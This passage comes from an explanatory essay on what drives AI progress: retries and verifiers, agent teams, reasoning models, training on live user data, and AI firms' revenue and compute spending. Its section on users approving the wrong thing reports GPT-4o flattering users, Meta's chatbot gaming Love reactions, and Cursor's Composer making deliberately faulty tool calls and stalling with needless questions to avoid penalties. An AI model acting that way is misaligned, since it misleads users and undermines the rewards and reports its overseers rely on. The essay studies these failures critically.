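There is a limit to what retries can achieve on harder problems. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher gave GPT-5 100 more tries at each of ten problems it had failed in every earlier run, and it solved none of them. Combining all the runs Epoch had collected, from many models, would probably still have left the share of problems solved below 70%. A few months later, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the hardest tier, the same share as a single run of the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, newer models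 had solved nearly all of a revised version of that tier. Epoch's tests suggest that retries alone would not have taken the older models that far.

In most work, the checker makes mistakes. The last row of the table levels off at 83% because wrong answers that pass the check end the search too early. The problem is worse on hard tasks. If a model succeeds only one time in ten, only 36% of the answers the same checker accepts are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that these false passes limit what retries can achieve, and that the best number of tries is often small.

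Without a checker, a system can return the most common answer across its tries. That helps when the model is usually right. But if the right answer turns up in 30% of tries and one particular wrong answer in 40%, more tries only make the system more likely to return the wrong one.

A second model can check the first one's work, though imperfectly. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks, using seven coding models. A standing instruction to test the work raised success by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified. A separate critic that looked at the work afresh, ran its own checks and sent its findings back for repair added 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the design. The critic raised costs by at most a quarter. Extra critics or rounds of review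 added as much as 3.5 points more on Terminal-Bench.

### Teams of agents

An agent and its critic already form a small team. Larger teams can divide up a job or try many approaches at once, but coordinating them also takes computing power, and agents can pass on each other's mistakes. Even if each agent makes few errors, they build up across the team, as they do over the steps of a long job, unless one of the agents catches them.

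The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test of two system designs on 44 supplier invoices. One passed each invoice through several agents in a fixed order, and the other added a supervisor that could send work back. The supervisor made the system slower and more expensive, but both designs resolved the same invoices. The errors in these invoices were clearly defined, so a second attempt might have helped more on ambiguous ones.

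The same test shows how much the other layers matter. A cheaper program for reading the documents produced messier text, and the main agent used 68% more computing per invoice to interpret it. The most expensive set of models resolved 91% of the invoices, while a mid-priced set resolved all of them.

Large teams are better suited to problems that divide into separate parts, or to problems where a checker can pick out one success among thousands of attempts. For example, a program can confirm a mathematical proof no matter how many failed attempts came before it.

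### How much remains undiscovered

These results reflect only the methods people have tried so far. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, argues that nobody can put an upper bound on what today's models could do with better methods. He considers the claim that the best current models could automate 95% of the tasks in AI research, given four years of work by a strong team and a tenth of the computing used in pretraining. Scher expects most people who worry about AI risk to think this claim is false, but he sees no way to prove that it is.

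To get the most out of a single model, researchers would have to try a huge range of prompts, harnesses and training methods on it. They have little reason to, because each model is soon out of date. By Scher's estimate, developers replace a base model in a little under a year and a flagship version in a few months. The tasks change too, from chatbots in 2023 and 2024 to coding agents since. He thinks the last models that people explored fully were the image model ResNet-50, from 2015, and the language model BERT, from 2018. Thousands of researchers spent years on each. On this view, developers neglect old models because new ones bring larger gains. Chipmakers similarly turned to multi-core processors only after older ways of speeding up chips had stalled.

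Others reply that reinforcement learning on many practice tasks already brings out much of the ability that is easy to get from a model, which leaves less for a clever prompt or harness to add on similar work. A model's performance on those tasks also gives a rough idea of what it could do elsewhere. If it is excellent at coding but makes silly mistakes running a small shop, better tools and training might bring its shopkeeping up to the level of its coding, but perhaps not far beyond. One guess is that spending vastly more on run-time computing would give users the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, at a price few would pay.

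For coding, the measurements mostly support this reply. Good harnesses differ by a few points, and 35 releases of one of them brought no clear improvement. Models probably have more unused ability in fields where they have had less practice, as the large gains from skill files in natural science suggest. But none of these studies involved anything close to four years of work on one model, so Scher's main point, that the upper bound is unknown, still holds, though the bound could be quite low.

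His example also allows for new training methods and a lot of computing power. A team that used both would be doing new research, even if it never trained a new base model. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, show how much such research can achieve.

### From step-by-step prompts to reasoning models

Reasoning models are the strongest example of a major advance that grew out of a trick users found. In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, noticed that the model did arithmetic better when a character in the story explained each step. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation and use earlier results in later steps.

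In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked solutions into the prompt, which raised the success rate of the company's PaLM model on school word problems from 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, and often wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that models could improve without worked solutions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised a GPT-3 model's score on one arithmetic test from 18% to 79%.

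These earlier methods did not change the model's weights. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues began to train models to write out their reasoning. They had a model do this on many questions, trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. Kim and colleagues use a recent version of this method. Their model attempts each problem eight times, a checker marks the attempts, and the model trains only on the successful ones. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

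OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to step-by-step reasoning on a much larger scale in o1, which it released in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1. In the simplest version, DeepSeek rewarded its existing base model, V3, for right answers and for following a set format. During this training, the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes, although nobody had given it examples of either.

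Researchers disagree about how much of this ability was already in the base models. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reasoning versions many tries at the same problems. The reasoning versions did better with one try, but with enough tries the base models solved more. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* that longer training taught a small model to solve some problems that its base model couldn't solve, however many tries it had.

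DeepSeek built R1 without training a new base model, so it counts as derivative innovation. It still took new research, because knowing how to prompt a model to reason step by step isn't enough to train one to reason well. DeepSeek used a reinforcement learning algorithm that its researchers had published in 2024. They also tried rewarding each step and searching through a tree of possible solutions, and reported that neither worked well at scale. The training required a strong base model and many problems whose answers a program could check. A smaller model trained with reinforcement learning reached only 47% on the AIME. The same model reached 73% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions.

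Anyone with access to GPT-3 could ask for step-by-step answers as soon as the trick became known, but researchers took more than two years after Wei and colleagues' paper to develop it into o1.

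## Turning everyday use into training data

A deployed model learns from its users only if the developer trains it on records of their use. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers still improve models mainly offline, using human-written examples or practice in simulated environments. Coding assistants are the best-documented exception, because programmers respond to each suggestion within seconds and the editor can record their responses.

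### From one suggestion to a new model

The code editor company Cursor has a model named Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. The system records the surrounding code, the suggestion and the programmer's response. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* re-creates this process with open software and counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

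The developer then turns the response into a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified scheme that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is therefore highest when the model makes a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to increase that average.

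This method needs users' responses to the current model's suggestions, so the data go out of date as soon as the weights change. Cursor releases the updated model and collects new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours each time. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million in an hour and a half.

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

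A developer can learn more from an interaction than whether the user approved. In *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Tencent used programmers' corrections as worked examples. Their system waits until a programmer has finished editing a piece of code, then treats the final version as the right answer. A second language model trims it to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords.

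In a chat, the user's next message can serve the same purpose. Suppose the user replies that she wanted the figures for 2025, not 2024. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the model's original answer with how the model would have answered if it had seen the reply, and trains the model towards the better-informed answer.

The developer can also turn a real job into a practice task. Reinforcement learning usually compares many attempts at the same problem, but a user will rate only one. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves a snapshot of the task so that the model can try again on its own. The model scores these extra attempts itself, using the user's one rating as a reference point.

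### What the products gained

The table lists reported gains from training on live use. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results.

| Product | What the model learned from | Reported gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | accepted and rejected suggestions | 28% higher acceptance rate | new model against old |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | users' responses to its edits | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies | A/B test |
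| Tencent CodeBuddy | code that users left in place | acceptance rate up from 25.7% to 35.7% | month by month |
| Meta AI chatbot | heart-shaped "Love" reactions | 28% more Love reactions | A/B test |

The new Tab model has a 28% higher acceptance rate but makes 21% fewer suggestions, so the total number accepted rises by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). It mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes the product less distracting but adds little to what the model can do.

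Tencent's result is more impressive. The share of code written by the AI rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model wasn't just making fewer suggestions. Among outside customers, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. However, the engineers kept improving how they selected and cleaned the data over the five months. They trained mainly on sets of 50,000 examples, while more than 10,000 daily users sent about 2.7 million requests a day. The improvement therefore came more from better data processing than from wider use.

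GitHub Copilot has far more use to draw on. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports over 61 billion requests in 90 days, about 680 million a day. Yet Copilot's engineers didn't use live approvals as the reward for the new model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that they started with recorded editing sessions, used AI to extend single edits into longer sequences, and had a language model grade the results.

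They did use records of accepted and rejected suggestions to test candidate models. Each candidate first faced 19 cases based on earlier failures, then larger test sets and trials by employees. The best went into A/B tests, most of which lasted at least a week. The final model and editor settings cut dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Changing only the editor so that ignored suggestions stopped reappearing cut dismissals by 22%.

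### Ten times the data, half the error

More use brings more data, but each new example tends to help less than the last. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of hundreds of training runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes E as the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and the last term as the loss added by having too little data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data cuts that last term to about half (10^−0.3), and a hundred times as much cuts it to about a quarter.

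The exponent is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.285, which means that halving the removable error takes about 11 times the data. One version of the analysis in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, gives 0.452, or about five times the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. All these estimates come from training on ordinary text, so 0.3 is only a rough guide for data from use.

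Diminishing returns are easy to miss while the number of users is growing quickly. With an exponent of 0.3, the removable error halves each time the total amount of data grows tenfold. If the total grows tenfold every year, the error halves every year. If use stops growing and the same amount of new data arrives each year, it takes until year 10 to halve the error left at the end of year 1, and until year 100 to halve it again. Even this assumes that old data stay useful and that new data aren't mostly repeats. Cursor's method depends on fresh responses, so with a steady number of users, Tab gets roughly the same amount of useful data in every round and can't build up a stock from earlier rounds.

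Data from everyday use steadily loses value when the tasks stay the same. A better model can change this by attracting new kinds of work. If an assistant that used to finish lines of code starts to build whole programs, its users will produce data on problems that the old records don't cover. But if new research made the model capable of those tasks, use alone did not keep the cycle of use and improvement going.

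Lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee better performance. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), models got better at matching recorded human driving as the data grew, following a power law. But when the models had to drive in a simulator, where each mistake affects what happens next, more data did not keep improving their driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly found that models trained to imitate drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

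Dong and colleagues saw no such plateau when they increased their training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They conclude that use can be an inexhaustible source of improvement. But the training set grew less than sevenfold, and performance could still rise over that range even with strongly diminishing returns. They also measured improvement by how closely the model's code resembled a reference answer.

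### When users approve of the wrong thing

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

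OpenAI didn't catch the problem in testing. The offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users. Three days after the release began, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

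The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the fault. It showed that users liked the answers, but OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer within seconds, long before finding out whether the advice was sound.

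*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version of the problem at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a Love reaction to about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When Meta pushed this training too far, the chatbot kept ending conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often react to a warm goodbye.

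Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding training examples with faulty tool calls, so Composer learned to make a faulty call whenever it was likely to fail at a task. Later it began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

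Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work doesn't get done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. But the GPT-4o episode shows that this safeguard fails when users like the faulty behavior. Dong and colleagues warn that even in programming, the code a user keeps may be a quick workaround that a model shouldn't copy.

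### Data that stay inside organisations

Much of the most useful data never reaches the developer. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train on code and other interaction data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out, but not on data from Business and Enterprise customers. Some institutions also restrict personal plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use them with university code unless they turn off training and get written approval first. As a result, a product can spread through large organisations without adding much to the developer's training data.

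Some knowledge also has little value outside the organisation it comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for complex tasks, each organisation may need its own cycle of use and improvement. An agent that learns how one hospital schedules operations may have to start again at another with different equipment, staff and rules. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could make AI much more useful to each customer without improving the best general model.

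### Self-driving cars and AlphaZero

The speed of the cycle depends on how long feedback takes and how much harm mistakes do. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. The rules of chess gave it a complete simulation, every game ended with a clear result, and losing did no harm. It could therefore try bad moves freely, and its supply of data depended on computing power rather than users.

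Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but it took more than two decades. Developers couldn't put a million cars that drove badly on public roads so that they could learn from experience. Crashes and near misses are some of the most useful events to learn from, but they are also the ones developers must work hardest to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor place many ordinary jobs between these two cases. An agent that books travel or answers customers can't kill anyone, but its mistakes are still expensive enough to make learning by trial and error difficult. Slow feedback also limits how often a system can be updated. Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 1,750 updates a year, while a system that learned from the results of a medical treatment might have to wait a year for one round of feedback.

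Better simulators can move a task closer to AlphaZero's end of the range. For instance, driving models can now practise in simulated traffic without putting anyone at risk. But simulation speeds up learning by replacing everyday use, so it doesn't support the view that progress depends on wide deployment.

### Other sources of training data

Developers have three main alternatives to data from everyday use.

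| Source | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | real tasks and reactions | noisy and often private |
| Commissioned expert work | reliable, and as difficult as the developer needs | expensive |
| Simulated tasks | many attempts with quick scores | only as good as the simulation and the scoring |
| Model-written data | cheap and plentiful | repeats the model's mistakes unless a check removes them |

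Expert work can be expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition, for which experienced developers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 programming tasks. At $100 an hour, that would be at least $4,000 per task, or $600,000 in all. A set of practice tasks built to the same standard would cost about as much. But an AI developer can reuse a good task many times, while a user's response to one suggestion may be useful only once.

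Simulated tasks are still the main way to train coding models, including Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't easily determine whether the user wanted a small repair or a complete rewrite. Live use provides this missing information about what users want.

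Further training of this general kind, with rewards but no new pretraining, can also produce larger gains than the live-use results above. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) started with Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning raised its pass rate on the main FrontierCode tasks from 30.1% to 42.3%. They attribute the gain to better infrastructure, more stable training, better data and new techniques for long tasks. A benchmark score isn't directly comparable with an acceptance rate, but it comes closer to measuring capability.

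GitHub's experience with an earlier Copilot model shows how recording people's work can improve training data. Engineers first trained the model on finished code changes, according to GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025). It did worse than an ordinary language model because the finished changes didn't show the order of programmers' edits, the edits they abandoned or the moments when they needed no suggestion. Recordings of real editing sessions solved the problem. But the recordings came from volunteers inside the company, and a small, carefully selected set worked better than a larger one. GitHub then improved the model further with practice graded by a model and training data written by a model.

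To learn how people work with a product, a developer needs users, but a few thousand may be enough. Only wide deployment can supply a large number of rare cases. If a problem comes up once in a million requests, a trial with 50,000 requests has about a 5% chance of including it. At Copilot's volume, it would come up about 680 times a day. Dong and colleagues suggest more broadly that data from use could eventually matter more than pretraining, because most of what experts know how to do never appears in public text.

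Everyday use could contribute more to AI progress if AI agents take on long professional jobs and firms agree to share the records. Most evidence so far comes from products that make short suggestions or edits, and the gains are mainly in how well the model suits its users. Cursor has one of the fastest cycles of retraining on data from use, but it still relies mainly on simulation. Data from everyday use therefore look like a valuable supplement to other training data, but are unlikely to produce the next major advance by themselves.

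## Paying for larger models out of revenue

Deployment also brings in money, which a developer can spend on chips, experiments and larger training runs. Anthropic's accounts show this in the most detail, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### From customers' bills to the next model

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging customers for how much they use Claude. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, puts usage charges at $26.3 billion and subscriptions at $6.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue was 13 times that of the same months in 2025.

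In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue on compute and infrastructure ($8.9 billion out of $16.3 billion). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this spending went to research and development, and less than a third to answering customers. So more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue went to computing for future models.

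Epoch AI compared three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that each used only a minority of its research compute for the final training runs that produce the models it sells. Revenue therefore pays for a lot of experimental compute as well as for larger models.

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from customers it already had. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention is about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Revenue could keep rising even if every firm had already bought access to a model, as long as firms gave the models more work.

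When chips are scarce, some of AI companies' extra revenue bids up the price of compute instead of buying more of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, while its compute bill rose by more than three-quarters, to $9.9 billion. About half of that bill was for capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts.

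### How much customers cover

In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI came close to covering its costs from revenue. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion that year, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure alone, and had an operating loss of more than $8 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The OpenAI figures come from accounts that the company did not file publicly, but that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

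The two companies' finances have since diverged. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic came close to breaking even over the first nine months of the year.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
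|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | over $12.6 billion | under 37% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | about $20.9 billion | about 48% |

OpenAI's latest share is probably too high, because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in stock. The company's revenue growth may also have stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, 2026) puts revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

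Anthropic's net losses look far worse than its operating results. In the first half of 2026 it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). When a company's value rises, those shares are worth more, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash.

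Anthropic's cash position is much healthier. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. Customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's current computing, and investors' money mostly backs its commitments to future purchases.

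### Promises that depend on growth

Those promises total about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045. The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

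Anthropic is counting on growth to make its later payments. After the first year, it owes about $378 billion over the three and a quarter years to the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. Compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To keep compute at that share, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It could plausibly manage this, having just grown 13-fold in a year, but its quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%.

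Investors can cover a shortfall for a while. Anthropic planned to sell 97% of the offered shares itself, so nearly all the proceeds would go to the business (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold more shares than planned, at a higher price. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the offering at about $81 billion, more than a year of committed payments and more than twice what customers had paid in the first nine months of 2026.

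Developers can also use future payments to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic expansion, which the company announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest loan works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips for five years.
2. A company set up for this one deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors and buys the chips.
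3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors charged 5.75% on the main part of the debt that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The difference is partly because lenders without the guarantee are also repaid last. Together, the guarantee and earlier repayment save up to $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate. Google gives similar support to about $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

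Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' computing. The $4.5 billion loan supports this, because its lenders accepted the risk that Anthropic might not repay. But most of the money depended on guarantees from companies that earn more when AI developers buy more chips. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic would find it harder to pay just as its guarantors' sales were falling. The Bank of England has called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026).

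### The cloud companies' spending

Large technology companies own most of the data centres, and they are spending far more than AI developers earn. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026) lists their plans for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of up to $740 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion.

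Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached a pace of $80 billion a year by the end of October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $130 billion, less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend this year. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the spending is not for these two customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The cloud companies also use AI chips for their own products, and some of their spending is on warehouses and ordinary servers.

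Even so, the tech companies' other businesses and lenders are paying for much of the expansion. Profits from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services funded it at first, but in 2026 they no longer cover the full cost. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Reuters reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

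The claim that use pays for progress is roughly true of Anthropic's current operations, about half true of OpenAI's, and mostly false of the wider build-out. Investors are paying for capacity years before they know whether customers will need it. This lets computing grow faster than revenue, but AI progress could slow if investors lost confidence, even while use was still rising.

Chip supply can limit training compute however much money developers have. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reports that the compute in the largest training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, while the total capacity of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold. A single leading run used about 2.5% of that capacity. If both trends continued, the largest run would need every leading AI chip in the world after about five and a half years. Growth in training compute would have to slow well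 before then unless chip capacity grew faster.

### When adoption is complete

Revenue has grown partly because more people use AI and partly because better models bring in more revenue per user. Once everyone who will adopt AI has done so, revenue can keep growing only if models improve. The calculation below uses round numbers to illustrate what this would mean for capability progress. It is not a published forecast.

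Let C be capability, A algorithmic efficiency, T compute, Y revenue, and U the share of potential users who have adopted AI. A yearly growth rate, compounded continuously, is written g, so gC is the growth rate of capability. A rate of 0.7 means doubling every year. The yearly gain in computing per dollar is h. The elasticity of X with respect to Z, written e(X,Z), is the percentage by which X rises when Z rises by 1%.

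Capability grows through better algorithms and more compute:

gC = e(C,A) gA + e(C,T) gT

If a developer spends a fixed share of revenue on compute, compute grows as fast as revenue plus the gain in computing per dollar:

gT = gY + h

Revenue grows when more people adopt AI and when better models earn more:

gY = gU + e(Y,C) gC

Substituting the third equation into the second, and the result into the first, gives:

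gC = e(C,A) gA + e(C,T) [gU + h + e(Y,C) gC]

Capability growth now appears on both sides, because capability raises revenue, which buys compute, which raises capability. Solving for gC gives:

gC = [e(C,A) gA + e(C,T)(gU + h)] / [1 − e(C,T) e(Y,C)]

This holds only if the product e(C,T) e(Y,C) is below 1. Suppose e(C,T) is 0.5 and e(Y,C) is 1. A new method that raises capability by 1% then raises revenue by 1%, which buys 1% more compute and raises capability by another 0.5%. The next round adds 0.25%, and so on, until the total approaches 2%, so reinvesting the revenue doubles the method's effect. If the product were 1 or more, the gains would not shrink from one round to the next, which is close to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

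The numerator contains three sources of growth: better algorithms, wider adoption and cheaper computing. Once adoption is complete, gU is zero and only the other two remain. Revenue multiplies the growth they provide, so if they provided none, capability would stop growing no matter how large revenue was.

Suppose both capability elasticities are 0.5. Algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of 1.1 (threefold a year), computing per dollar at 0.3, and adoption at 0.5, which is close to the recent growth in daily use among US employees. The table gives the resulting growth rate of capability, with the yearly multiple in brackets.

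| Case | If e(Y,C) = 1 | If e(Y,C) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 1.9 (6.7-fold) | 1.27 (3.5-fold) |
| No growth in adoption | 1.4 (4.1-fold) | 0.93 (2.5-fold) |
| No research | 0.8 (2.2-fold) | 0.53 (1.7-fold) |
| Neither | 0.3 (1.3-fold) | 0.2 (1.2-fold) |

In both columns, complete adoption costs about a quarter of the growth rate, while an end to research costs more than half.

The value of 0.5 for the capability elasticities has some support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute is 0.454. The estimate comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. Since algorithmic efficiency multiplies training compute, the same elasticity should apply to both.

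The right-hand column looks more realistic than the left. If e(Y,C) is 1, compute must grow 15-fold a year, about three times as fast as it really has. A rough estimate from past growth also gives a value below 1. Epoch AI found that leading developers' revenue was growing threefold a year, a rate of 1.1. If adoption contributed 0.5 of that, better models contributed the other 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by the time horizon's growth rate, about 1.3 a year, would put e(Y,C) a little under 0.5. At 0.5, compute grows about 4-fold a year, which matches its past growth.

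Competition helps explain why revenue rises more slowly than capability. A better model may be worth much more to customers, but rivals soon offer something similar and prices fall. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A single company can grow faster than the industry by winning customers from its rivals, so Anthropic's 13-fold growth is weak evidence about e(Y,C) for AI as a whole.

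### What the simple model leaves out

A developer could double the share of its revenue that it spends on compute, for example by cutting other costs or raising money from investors. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would multiply capability by the square root of 2, an increase of about 41%. To get the same increase again, the developer would have to double the share again. Outside money can therefore delay a slowdown for years, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate that revenue can support.

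Chips also last for several years, so total computing power keeps growing for some time after spending levels off. Suppose the cloud companies have been buying 80% more chips each year, each chip lasts five years, and the companies then hold purchases steady. In the first year, most of their chips would be new and few would be wearing out, so their total stock would more than double over the next four years, even if chips got no better.

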